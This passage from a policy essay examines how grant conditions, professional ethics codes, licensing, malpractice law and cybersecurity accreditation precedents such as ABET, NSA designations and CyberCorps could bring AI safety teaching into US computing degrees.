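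AI safety training could be easier to evaluate, since much of it teaches practical skills. An examiner can give students an agent with access to a test email account and see who limits its permissions before starting it. Concrete material may also produce better results. The inspector general's staff cited a 2016 review that found training on plagiarism, a specific skill with clear rules, seemed to work better than general training on integrity.

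### Research security training

The newest training condition concerns research security, the protection of federally funded work from theft and interference by foreign governments. The CHIPS and Science Act, signed on August 9, 2022, gave every federal research agency 12 months to require such training in its applications (*Research security training requirement for federal research award personnel*), but the agencies took longer. The Department of Energy began on May 1, 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*. The NSF planned to start that October, but a lapse in its funding delayed the rule to December 2 (NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* and FAQ). The NIH followed for applications due on or after May 25, 2026, according to its international research office, the Fogarty International Center.

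Congress and the agencies fixed several weaknesses of the RCR rule. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) names the topics that training must address, including cybersecurity, foreign interference and conflicts of interest. Each senior person on a proposal and the university must both certify that the person finished the training within the previous 12 months.

| | NSF research ethics (2010 rule) | NIH research ethics | Research security |
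|---|---|---|---|
| Who must train | Students and postdocs whom an NSF research grant pays | People on NIH training awards | Senior and key people on a proposal |
| Minimum content | None | Eight hours in person on a full set of topics | A list of topics, with no minimum hours |
| How often | Once is enough | Each career stage, and at least every four years | Within 12 months before a proposal |
| Who vouches for it | An official certifies that a plan exists | Reviewers rate the plan | Each person and the university certify completion |

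The training is still brief. Five agencies, including the Defense Department and the Department of Agriculture, accept a single condensed online module, and the University of San Diego meets the requirement with a one-hour course from CITI. A shared module spares professors from repeating nearly identical training for each agency, but it makes the whole requirement depend on the quality of an hour's material. It is too early to know whether the rules have led professors to disclose more or take better care of their data.

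The 2022 act also widened the older RCR requirement to cover faculty and other senior personnel as well as students. Plans must now include mentoring, awareness of research security threats, and the federal rules on exports and disclosure (U.S. Code). Congress could add AI safety to these required subjects with a short amendment, at least for projects that build or run AI systems.

### Reading First and Constitution Day

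Schools offer a better test of what happens when a government pays for teaching itself. Reading First, part of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, gave states about $1 billion a year to improve reading lessons from kindergarten to third grade. Schools had to use methods with scientific support and cover five components: hearing the sounds in words, phonics, fluency, vocabulary and comprehension. States awarded the grants and approved the programs because federal law bars the Department of Education from choosing a curriculum.

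Some officials tried to choose reading programs anyway. The department's inspector general investigated after complaints from three groups that represented different reading programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reading First*. In September 2006, the inspector general concluded that officials may have meant to "stack" the panels that reviewed applications with people who favored one teaching method, *Federal Review of Reading First Identifies Serious Problems* (Manzo, 2006) reported. Officials had also pressed one state and several school districts over which programs they used, and they pressed the districts after the application process was over.

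The Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *The Reading First Program's Grant Application Process* (2006) questioned whether the department had complied with the ban on federal control of curriculum, but did not find that it had broken the ban. The program's director, Chris Doherty, was leaving by then, according to an internal email in Eduwonk's *The Bushies Bungle The Most Popular Part of NCLB!* (2006).

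The case shows how a legal ban can fail in practice. Officials did not need to order anyone to buy a particular textbook, because a state that wants a grant will listen to the people who judge its application and has little reason to complain if it gets the money. According to GAO's *Reading First*, a 2007 report by Congress's auditors, the department also had no written procedures for its monitoring visits, so states did not always understand what it expected of them. An agency that funded AI safety courses could avoid some of these problems by publishing its criteria and letting outside reviewers apply them.

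The department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, also paid for a careful evaluation, the *Reading First Impact Study Final Report* (2008) by Gamse, Jacob and colleagues. Some districts had ranked their schools by need or a similar measure and funded those above a cutoff. The study compared schools just above and just below the cutoff. These schools are much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the grant. This design is called regression discontinuity.

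The grants changed teaching. First- and second-grade teachers in funded schools spent about 59 minutes a day on the five components, which was 7 minutes more than they would have spent without the grant in first grade and 10 minutes more in second. Their lessons also became slightly more explicit. But the grants had no statistically significant effect on reading comprehension in first, second or third grade. The one clear gain for pupils was in first graders' decoding (turning printed letters into words) in spring 2007.

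Supporters of the program reasonably objected that unfunded schools in the same districts may have adopted similar methods, since the ideas and some of the training were spreading anyway, and that this would hide part of the benefit. The study measured the effect of receiving the grant, so it could not show whether the methods themselves worked. Even so, a program with large sums, detailed rules and close supervision changed lessons but produced no detectable gain in its main goal. Congress cut the program's budget by more than half for 2008 and ended its funding the following year.

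Constitution Day is at the other extreme. Congress gave schools and colleges no money for the program they must hold on the Constitution each September, and the law sets no minimum length or content and no penalty. The Department of Education told institutions about the duty in 2005 and let them decide how to meet it. They do not have to report what they did, and the department does not appear to have punished anyone for doing nothing. Many colleges hold a lecture or hand out pocket copies of the Constitution. The program gives no reason to think that students learn much from such a requirement.

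### Reviews before the work starts

Some grant conditions set rules for how researchers work but leave their training up to them. The best-known example is the NIH's rules for combining DNA from different organisms. In 1974, biologists who had learned to do this asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. A conference at Asilomar, California, followed in 1975, and the NIH issued its rules in June 1976.

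An institution that receives NIH money for this work must have a safety committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, with at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. The committee reviews experiments, and scientists cannot begin the more dangerous kinds until it approves them. The rules cover all such research at the institution, including projects that companies pay for. If the institution ignores the rules, the NIH can suspend or end its funding.

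In the early 1980s the NIH disciplined Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost grant money after trying gene therapy on two patients overseas without the necessary approval. Laboratories also had to train their staff in containment, which was obviously useful because a committee would ask how the staff would handle the organisms.

Committees like these still operate at universities and companies fifty years later, and since June 2025 the NIH has required them to publish the minutes of their meetings. The funding rule behind them has affected working practice far more than anything in RCR training has.

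The system's incident reporting was much weaker. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The NIH then asked other researchers who used the same type of virus about harm to their patients, and learned of 691 serious incidents. The researchers had reported only 39 of them as the rules required. Reviewers can stop an experiment before it starts, but they depend on the researchers to tell them what went wrong afterward. An AI grant that requires incident reporting is likely to have the same problem, and should include some way to check for unreported incidents.

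Stanford has tried a similar review for AI. In 2020, a group led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI to withhold research grants from professors until their projects had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants wrote a short statement about how their research could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement, raised concerns and sometimes asked for changes.

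The review filled a gap in existing oversight. Universities have boards that protect human research subjects, but under federal rules those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project to build a better voice-cloning model could pass such a board without anyone asking whether the model could be used for fraud.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small and recorded the opinions of people who had just received a grant from the program. The panel did not check later whether the projects had done what they promised. But the process changed some research plans before work began, which online training has never been shown to do, and it took each team a few hours at most.

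Stanford has used the review in later funding rounds and for some grants outside AI. No federal agency appears to have adopted the power to withhold money, which gave the review its force. Congress took a small step in that direction with the CHIPS and Science Act, in which it told the NSF to have applicants address the foreseeable ethical and social concerns that their research raises. In late 2023 the foundation asked the public how it should do this. The result could resemble Stanford's review if reviewers can refuse money over a poor answer, but it will resemble the RCR certification if they only check that the applicant wrote a paragraph.

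A review condition, unlike a course, would teach students through their own projects. A doctoral student who has to explain to a panel how she will contain an agent that can run code will learn something about oversight. Students outside funded projects would learn nothing from the condition.

### What federal money can reach now

The federal government pays for a little more than half of all research at US universities and, by rough estimate, two thirds of academic research in computing. The NSF has for years estimated that it provides around 80% of federal support for basic computer science research at universities, so it could set grant terms that nearly every research department would have to take seriously.

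The NSF's position has become less certain since 2025. It ended more than 1,500 grants in spring 2025, with the heaviest losses in its education programs, and courts later restored some of the grants. The White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

This instability may lead some universities to accept more terms, as Columbia did, but a professor who expects the next grant to be cut off halfway through has less reason to redesign a course for it. After the government's demands on Harvard, universities would also scrutinize any new grant condition that mentioned teaching, even a harmless one.

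Computing departments also have other sources of funding. They pay for undergraduate teaching mostly from tuition and state funds, and AI companies support some of their research. A company that offers a laboratory free computing time can set its own terms or none.

The larger limit is how few students the grants pay. In recent years the NSF has supported about 30,000 undergraduates and 40,000 graduate students a year across all fields. Its computing directorate has about a ninth of the budget. If it also accounted for a ninth of those undergraduates, it would support around 3,300. US colleges award about 110,000 computing bachelor's degrees a year, so at least 440,000 students must be working toward one at any time. On those assumptions, a condition on NSF computing grants would cover less than 1% of computing undergraduates. Other agencies would add some, and CyberCorps scholarships, which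 pay for cybersecurity degrees, reach a few thousand more students over several years, but the total would still be very small.

Grant conditions would cover doctoral students far better. Many live on research assistantships paid for by federal grants, and some will go on to build the most capable AI systems. They also teach undergraduates as assistants and, later, as professors. Grant conditions complement accreditation fairly well, because ABET's criteria mostly affect bachelor's degrees at less famous universities, while research grants mostly affect doctoral students at the famous ones. Neither would cover master's students, who usually pay their own way.

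### Bills that would pay for AI education

Members of Congress have introduced several bills to fund teaching about AI. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Act of 2023 defined AI literacy to include the technology's limitations and the ethical questions around its use. The NSF AI Education Act of 2024 would have created scholarships and fellowships for studying AI. The LIFT AI Act of 2025 would have the NSF award grants for AI literacy materials in schools. All three offer money to applicants, and none would make a university's other grants depend on teaching AI safety.

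The CREATE AI Act comes closer to a condition on conduct. It would set up a public pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, and its 2023 version would have required the pool's managers to set up a process for reviewing applications on grounds that included ethics and safety. Academics badly need computing power, so a review that controlled access to it could influence them as much as one that controlled a grant.

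State legislators have mostly added AI to curriculum guidance without tying it to funding. In 2024, California passed a law requiring the state's curriculum commission to consider AI literacy, including its ethical side, when it next revises the frameworks for several school subjects. The New Jersey bills on model curricula for public colleges take a similar approach.

Amending the RCR statute would take much less political effort than passing any of the federal bills. Congress could add a fourth subject to the list that training plans must cover for projects that develop AI systems or give them the ability to act. To avoid producing another online module, it would also have to copy the NIH's minimum hours and its ban on online-only training. It could then follow Stanford's example and require the NSF to release the money only after someone outside the project had read the team's plan for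 testing and shutting down its system.

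## How professional codes gain or lack force

A code of ethics could cover a programmer's whole career, whereas a grant condition lasts only as long as the grant and an accreditor's influence on students ends at graduation. Computing has had such codes for decades, and their provisions on AI risk go further than the curriculum guidelines or ABET's criteria. But they have little force, because computing lacks the licensing boards and court rulings that give lawyers and civil engineers a reason to follow their codes.

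### What the codes ask of people who build AI

Three codes matter most in the United States. ACM adopted its first code in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. IEEE, the main society for electrical and electronics engineers, has its own. In late 1998, ACM and IEEE's Computer Society approved a joint code, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, as the standard for teaching and practicing software engineering.

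Only ACM's code has a rule about machine learning. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often while it is in use, or not deploy it. ACM wrote the rule before companies sold AI agents, but it fits agents well because nobody can list in advance everything an agent with access to email might do. A company that tested an agent once and then released it would break the rule. Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision, wanted programmers and company leaders to look routinely for the harm that new technology might do, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. Under another principle in ACM's code, members should take special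 care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure.

IEEE members agree to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. They also agree to improve people's understanding of "intelligent systems," a duty that covers explaining AI but not testing it. Under the joint code, software engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests.

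The codes are strongest on incident reporting, the safety topic that CS2023 leaves out of its AI area. Under the ACM code, members who see signs of danger should report them, and may need to go outside their organization if its leaders do nothing. None of the three codes mentions autonomous agents, so readers have to work out from general duties what permissions to give an agent and how to stop it.

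### How societies discipline their members

People can file complaints against ACM members, normally within 180 days of the conduct. The chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics can decline to pursue a complaint. Otherwise an inquiry follows, and the penalties range from a letter of admonishment to a publishing ban or expulsion. A member who contests the penalty can have a hearing before ACM's Council, and the penalty stands only if three-fourths of all Council members agree. Appeals now go to ACM's separate Appeals Committee.

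These procedures would work badly for AI accidents. A failure may come to light years after an engineer skipped a test. ACM may also decline a complaint if another organization has a greater interest in it, or if a court or government agency is already dealing with the matter, as would probably be the case with most serious accidents.

ACM's best-known expulsion was for peer-review misconduct, not unsafe software. In June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM. Li had passed reviewers' names and scores to his graduate student and got reviewers to post comments the student had written at his direction. ACM banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036.

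That penalty hurts a professor, who needs to publish, but an engineer who releases an untested agent can lose ACM membership and keep their job. ACM usually keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many it handles, but it does not appear to have publicly disciplined anyone for building a dangerous product. IEEE can also censure, suspend or expel its members. The joint software engineering code has no membership of its own, so nobody can expel an engineer for breaking it.

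### Three ways a code can bind people who never joined

A private society's code can gain force when a state licensing authority adopts it, a court treats it as evidence of proper care, or an accreditor requires schools to teach it. Legal ethics rules have all three kinds of backing. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, and state supreme courts adopt versions of them and can disbar lawyers who break them, even those who don't belong to the ABA. In 2012 the ABA added a comment that competent lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and about 40 states have since adopted it.

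| Source of force | Law | Civil engineering | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | State courts adopt conduct rules and can disbar | State boards set conduct rules and can revoke a license | No license that most programmers need |
| Courts | A broken rule can be evidence in a malpractice suit | Some courts apply malpractice law | Courts have almost always refused to apply malpractice law |
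| Accreditor | Students must take at least two credit hours on professional responsibility | Graduates must be able to recognize professional responsibilities | Graduates must be able to recognize professional responsibilities, which ABET does not define |

Computing therefore has only part of the accreditation link. Texas and several other states tried for about twenty years to create the licensing link.

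### The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board to recognize software engineering as a discipline it would license. Supporters hoped licensing would improve education and practice. The board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define the exam.

ACM's Council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing software engineers, calling it "premature." In June 2000 it withdrew from a committee it ran with the Computer Society because it thought the committee was focusing too much on licenses. Communications of the ACM explained that software engineers could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, so they would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The Council also thought the public would take a license as a guarantee that its holder could produce reliable software, which nobody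 knew how to guarantee. Communications of the ACM reported that some members of an ACM panel had hoped licensing would help the field mature, but the Council thought the possible harm was greater.

An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson raised more objections to licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, in Communications of the ACM. Nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company, so a licensing requirement would not cover almost anyone who writes safety-critical software. The exam had to be multiple choice because candidates had challenged subjective grading, and the task force doubted that such a test could measure skill in safety-critical work. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam. It was also unclear which of a project's designers, coders, testers and managers would need a license.

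Most of these points apply equally to AI. The people who affect an agent's safety include those who choose its training data, those who test it, and the hospital employee who connects it to patient records. A multiple-choice exam could test whether a candidate knows what a permission is, but hardly whether the candidate would notice that an agent had too many. The Council's worry about false guarantees is weaker, because most patients understand that a medical license does not guarantee they will recover.

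Texas went ahead with licensing software engineers without ACM's support. Four years later, *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, by two Rice professors in Communications of the ACM, reported that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative." The professors had feared that it would force computing departments to seek accreditation, but no student had asked them about licensing or accreditation. Their department did rename its software engineering course "software construction." The two professors were not neutral, since they had opposed licensing from the start, but later events supported them.

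Supporters then tried to create a national exam. In 2008 the Texas board, the National Society of Professional Engineers and two IEEE bodies approached the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes licensing exams for the states. They showed that at least ten states would offer the exam, and Texas stopped issuing software engineering licenses in 2009 to wait for it.

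*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how a committee chose the exam's content. The committee surveyed software professionals about what a newly licensed engineer must know to protect the public, and received 323 replies from 4,386 working addresses. On average, respondents gave safety, security and privacy just under 10% of the exam. The committee raised that to 14%, or 12 of the 80 questions. Laplante and colleagues expected that once the exam existed, ten states would require licenses for software work that could affect public safety, and the other states would follow.

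The exam began in April 2013. It had 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and only 19 people registered for April 2018, according to NCEES. NCEES rules call for a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row. The council last gave the exam in April 2019.

Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, blames the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, since many good software engineers had never studied its subjects. He recommends the computer engineering exam, which covers some software, as the remaining route to a license. The exemption for company employees probably mattered more, because even a well-prepared engineer has little reason to take an exam that no employer asks for.

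About 40% of civil engineers held licenses in 2001, compared with 10% of electrical engineers, largely because state agencies will approve many building and road designs only if a licensed engineer has signed them. A state could create the same demand for licenses in computing by requiring a licensed person to approve any AI agent that controls, say, a water system. But examiners would first need an agreed body of knowledge about testing agents, because without it the signature would mean very little.

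### Why courts give computing codes little weight

If a careless programmer injures someone, the victim can sue for ordinary negligence, and the jury decides whether the programmer took reasonable care. The jury can consider what others in the industry do, but it can also find the whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them.

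Malpractice suits against doctors and lawyers normally use a different standard from ordinary negligence suits. The jury decides whether the defendant followed practices that others in the profession accept, and may not reject those practices as unreasonable. A code of ethics has little influence on the legal duty in an ordinary negligence suit, but it can strongly influence it in a malpractice suit if the code reflects what members of the profession actually do.

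Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, writes in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM) that every court to consider the question has refused to treat software developers as professionals. One older decision, *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), did hold an accounting firm's computer consultants to a professional standard, but later courts have declined to follow it. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the judge listed features of a profession that programming lacks, including licenses, long formal training, and a code of ethics with a system for disciplining members.

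Choi thinks this list is a poor test. It resembles lists that sociologists used in the early twentieth century to separate "gentlemanly" occupations from common ones, and many occupations have met its conditions without persuading a court. He proposes that courts use the malpractice standard when three things are true: practitioners must use judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are therefore inevitable, and society needs the work anyway. He thinks software development qualifies because any complex program contains undetected faults, however carefully people test it. ACM's Council had treated the same uncertainty as a reason against licensing. A court could adopt Choi's proposal without waiting for a legislature because it does not require licenses.

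Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that people who train models have less discretion than programmers do. They mostly use existing learning software and adjust a few settings, and they can measure errors more easily, so experts may come to agree on standards. He also thought that AI services were not yet essential to society. For now he favors strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm however careful they were, and a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agreed. He suggests that courts could later apply malpractice law where experts still disagree and ordinary negligence where they have settled on standards.

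A code's effect in court would depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a court would not ask whether the developer had followed ACM's code. In an ordinary negligence suit, the victim's lawyer could show the jury the clause on "extraordinary care," and the jury could give it weight or ignore it. In a malpractice suit, the clause could nearly decide the case, but only if developers generally obeyed it. If most companies released agents after an afternoon of testing, a developer who did the same would have followed custom and would probably win a malpractice suit. Ordinary negligence law would then do more for safety, because a jury could find the custom itself careless.

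Choi's account of AI work fits training an image classifier better than building an agent. Building an agent requires deciding which tools it may use and when it must ask a person, and experts do not agree on either. People also depend on AI more than they did when he wrote. By his own test, the case for malpractice law in AI has become stronger since 2024.

### Should AI developers be a profession?

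In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) goes further than Choi, proposing that AI engineers be required to hold a license to build commercial products and that the profession set technical standards and police its own members. One attraction of licensing is that it would help an engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test. The engineer could say that she would lose her license if she approved the release, and the manager could not easily replace her, because other engineers would also have licenses to lose.

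The idea also directs attention to the workers who design and test AI systems. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that most approaches to AI safety concentrate on the systems and overlook these workers. Danny Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) predicts that courts will come under pressure to consider them. When software takes over a task from a doctor, the victim of a mistake can no longer sue the doctor, and the developer becomes the next likely defendant.

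The main argument against holding individual developers professionally liable is that they often don't make the decisions that matter. Executives set release dates and testing budgets, and a company could let an engineer take the blame for a schedule he or she had opposed. Knight and Leveson also warned that malpractice insurance could be expensive, and that lawyers and insurers might end up defining good practice. A licensed profession can also raise its entry requirements, which would shut out many capable AI developers who have no computing degree. These are good reasons to prefer rules on companies for now, but they are weaker arguments against letting courts use a professional standard, since that would not stop anyone from working.

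### ABET's proposal to define "professional responsibilities"

The link between accreditation and professional codes may soon become stronger. ABET already requires computing graduates to be able to "recognize professional responsibilities" and make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles, but it doesn't define those responsibilities. According to CSAB, the CAC approved a definition in July 2026 that would make them the duties to people, organizations, society or the environment found in "established codes of professional ethics and conduct."

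This definition would tie a degree requirement to documents that ABET does not control. If ACM added a duty to test AI agents for dangerous behavior, accredited programs would arguably have to teach students to recognize that duty without waiting for ABET's own revision process, which takes two years or more. Because the duty would fall under a student outcome, departments would also have to assess whether students had learned it.

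The wording lets departments avoid this in several ways. The definition names no code, so a department could choose IEEE's, which has no rule on machine learning. The word "established" might exclude a recent revision. An evaluator might also accept a quiz on matching principles to their numbers as evidence that students can "recognize" responsibilities, although the second half of the outcome, on making judgments, should require more. ABET could close the first two gaps by referring to "the current ACM code."

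Some departments may object that ACM would be writing degree requirements without a vote by ABET. ACM published drafts of its 2018 code for comment, so outsiders would have some say. A federally recognized accreditor might have more trouble tying its requirements to an association's code, because the new federal rule separates accreditors from professional associations, but ABET is outside the federal recognition system.

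### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Teaching the ACM code would help only if people who know it behave differently. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) with 63 students in a third-year software engineering course and 105 US developers with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on ACM's code, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios about issues such as collecting user data, poor code quality and honesty to customers. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

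The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would build such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not.

The study is too small to show that the code has no effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a change of 10 or 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code added to that message. Participants reported what they would do, but they might act differently under pressure from a manager. Excluding students who had not opened or spent time on the background page did not change the result, but the researchers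 could not make the same check for the professionals.

In other fields, several earlier studies found that people with a code made fewer unethical choices, but others, including the 1998 study of business students that McNamara and colleagues adapted, found no significant effect. No replication with software developers seems to be widely known. McNamara and colleagues' experiment tested a few minutes of reading, not a course in which students argue about cases.

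The study's most useful finding may be about real cases. When the researchers asked students whether they had recognized any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. It Will Never Work in Theory's *ethics in decision making* (2022) notes that the sample is small. The researchers also did not control which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study could not test the effect on professionals. But the result agrees with research on ethics training, where courses built on real cases did better. A department that wants students to remember the rule on machine learning would probably do better to have them investigate an AI system that failed than to hand out the code.

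## Cybersecurity: the closest precedent in computing

Of the subjects that outside bodies have pushed into US computing degrees, security is the closest to AI safety. ABET made it compulsory in every computing degree it accredits, while federal agencies certified colleges that teach it in depth and paid for scholarships. The federal programs have probably helped produce more security specialists, but there is much less evidence that ABET's requirement changed how ordinary programmers write code.

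### One line in ABET's criteria

According to Schilling, a 2008 interim revision of the computer science curriculum guidelines mentioned "urgent requests" from companies for compulsory security teaching. The 2013 edition made security its own subject area. ABET's engineering commission, which accredits software engineering degrees, required them to cover security from 2016–17. ABET's computing side approved its requirement on October 20, 2017. The requirement was optional for reviews in 2018–19 and compulsory from 2019–20, eleven years after the interim revision.

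*An Analysis of ABET's Revised Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (Debnath, Kim and Lu, 2018) compares the old and new criteria. Under the old criteria, only information technology degrees had to cover security as a topic. Other computing degrees had a vaguer duty to give graduates an understanding of "professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues," but because this was a student outcome, departments had to assess whether students attained it. In the revision, ABET added "Principles and practices for secure computing" to the topics every curriculum must include and dropped the word "security" from that outcome. More departments then had to teach security, but the outcomes no longer named it as something to assess.

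ABET kept the 2017 wording in its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2022*. The 2023 edition replaced it with "Principles and practices of security and privacy in computing," which ABET still uses for reviews in 2026–27. ABET has never set a minimum number of hours for this requirement, so security and privacy now have to share whatever time a department gives them.

ABET has separate criteria for cybersecurity degrees. Its Computing Area Delegation released a draft in August 2017, and the criteria now require at least 45 credit hours of computing and security courses. A student in an ordinary computer science degree might get only a few lectures on security.

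### What the NSA asks of a college

The National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes protecting the government's most sensitive networks, launched the National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity in 1999. Most of these "centers" are ordinary colleges, and many are community colleges. The NSA can set detailed standards for them because colleges volunteer for the program and the ban on federal control of curriculum applies to Department of Education programs, not the NSA's.

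NSA's *NCAE-C 2025 Designation/Re-designation Requirements* (2025) describes what a college must do to earn a designation in cyber defense:

1. It chooses a degree, minor or certificate that is at least three years old and that students have already completed.
2. It matches the required courses to "knowledge units," which are groups of related topics and learning outcomes. A bachelor's program must cover 22 of them: three foundational units, five core units and 14 from a list of options. Elective courses do not count, because every student has to cover the material.
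3. It submits recent syllabi, samples of student work, assessment results, and instructions for hands-on labs in at least three courses.
4. Once reviewers have validated the program, the college applies for designation. It must have regional accreditation and a cybersecurity center, provide evidence that its own systems are secure, and bring security into other subjects.

Reviewers come from the NSA and from colleges in the program. A college that submits its application more than 15 days late goes on probation, during which it cannot apply for the program's grants. Colleges must match their courses to units again every five years.

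This is far more demanding than ABET's one-line requirement, but it applies only to the program the college chose. A college could hold the designation for its cybersecurity degree while its computer science majors, who will write much more of the world's software, never take a security course.

Designation gives a college a national credential for recruiting students, contact with employers, training for professors and a better chance at some grants, but it does not guarantee any money. These benefits have attracted many colleges. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 365 members in a study that used data up to 2020. The University of West Florida (UWF), itself a member, has since put the total at more than 495.

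### Scholarships in return for government work

The NSF's CyberCorps program has paid for students to study security since 2001. The NSF makes grants of up to $2.5 million to colleges, which choose the students. The scholarships pay tuition and a stipend of $27,000 for undergraduates or $37,000 for graduate students. Afterward, recipients must work in a government security or AI job for at least as long as the scholarship lasted, or repay the money. In 2026, 106 colleges were participating, according to NSF's *FAQ*, and nine states had none.

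The NSA designation and the scholarships are linked, but less tightly than the program's website suggests. The CAE Community, the network of designated colleges, describes designation as allowing a college to apply for the scholarship program. The current rules, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, require a college to document a strong existing program in AI or cybersecurity, which it can do with an NSA designation, ABET accreditation or equivalent evidence. A college with neither credential can therefore still win a grant, although the designation makes it easier to document a strong program.

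The scholarships also depend on government hiring. The federal hiring freeze and job cuts of 2025 made it hard for many recipients to find the government jobs they had promised to take, and left some facing large debts. A similar scholarship for AI safety would need agencies to have jobs for its graduates.

### AI in the federal programs

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told the NSF to set up scholarships for service in AI and to explore a centers program for AI, according to the CAE Community (2025). The NSF and the centers program began drafting AI content in February 2024 and allowed six months for the work. The NSA launched the result, called CyberAI, in 2025. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a presentation on how CyberAI works by Blair Taylor of Towson University, one of the project's leaders.

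Colleges can offer two programs. "AI for Cybersecurity" teaches students to use AI to defend networks. "Security of AI" teaches them to protect AI systems themselves, with required units on adversarial learning, on securing an AI system throughout its life, and on governance, law and ethics. By July 2026 the NSA had validated programs at 12 colleges. Ten offered the first program and three offered the second, including Old Dominion University, which offered both. Only colleges that already hold a designation in cyber defense or cyber operations are eligible for the new AI designation.

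"Security of AI" is the closest thing to AI safety in either federal program, and it clearly covers robustness against attackers. But a college needs to choose only one of two further units, "Model Selection, Evaluation & Specification" and "Risk Management of AI," so it can leave out the first, which is the most likely to include testing for dangerous behavior. No unit title includes autonomous agents or incident reporting, although professors could fit both into several units.

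In 2026 the NSF renamed its scholarships CyberAICorps and added course requirements. Students who specialize in cybersecurity must take at least four courses in it and two in AI. Students who specialize in AI must take four AI courses and two in cybersecurity. The NSF lets colleges count AI material in cybersecurity courses as a full AI course if there is enough of it and they can justify the substitution. This is sensible for small departments, but it also makes it easier to relabel existing courses. The NSF made the first awards, to 14 universities, in 2026.

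The federal programs moved faster than ABET, whose AI criteria can first apply in fall 2027, because the NSA did not have to wait for public comment or a vote. But the NSA revised the units after launching them, and experts and pilot colleges were still working on changes in spring 2026.

### Did courses change?

Both levers put requirements in writing. The best evidence of how programs carry out ABET's requirement is Schilling's review of the catalogs of 81 accredited computer science programs, chosen at random from 359. He found that 43% required a course focused on security, including programs that let students choose one from a list. Another 19% covered security inside other required courses. For the remaining 38%, the catalog did not show where students learned about security.

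Given the sample size, the true share that requires a course could be anywhere from about a third to a little over half. Schilling also hoped his picture was too pessimistic, since instructors often teach more than the catalog mentions and ABET's evaluators see more detailed documents. More importantly, he did not compare the programs with their own catalogs from before 2019, or with unaccredited programs. Some of the 43% must have required the course already, so his figures cannot show how many departments added one because of ABET.

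The leading departments, many of which are not accredited, were doing very little about security. The security company CloudPassage reviewed 121 programs in 2016 and found that none of the top ten in the *U.S. News* ranking required a security course. Among the top 36, only the University of Michigan did. In 2019 Jack Cable, then a student at Stanford, checked 24 top-ranked undergraduate programs and found that only the University of California, San Diego required one. These counts are old and leave out security material taught within other courses, but they suggest that departments with little need for ABET's approval had not acted on the 2013 guidelines.

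The NSA designation seems to have had a small effect on ordinary computer science degrees. In Schilling's sample, designated colleges were slightly clearer about where computer science students learned security. The difference was greatest at colleges designated in cyber operations, which is rooted in computer science and engineering. Colleges designated for research looked no different from undesignated ones. Having security experts on campus may help a department add a security course, but it does not ensure that the degree includes one.

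### What students and developers do

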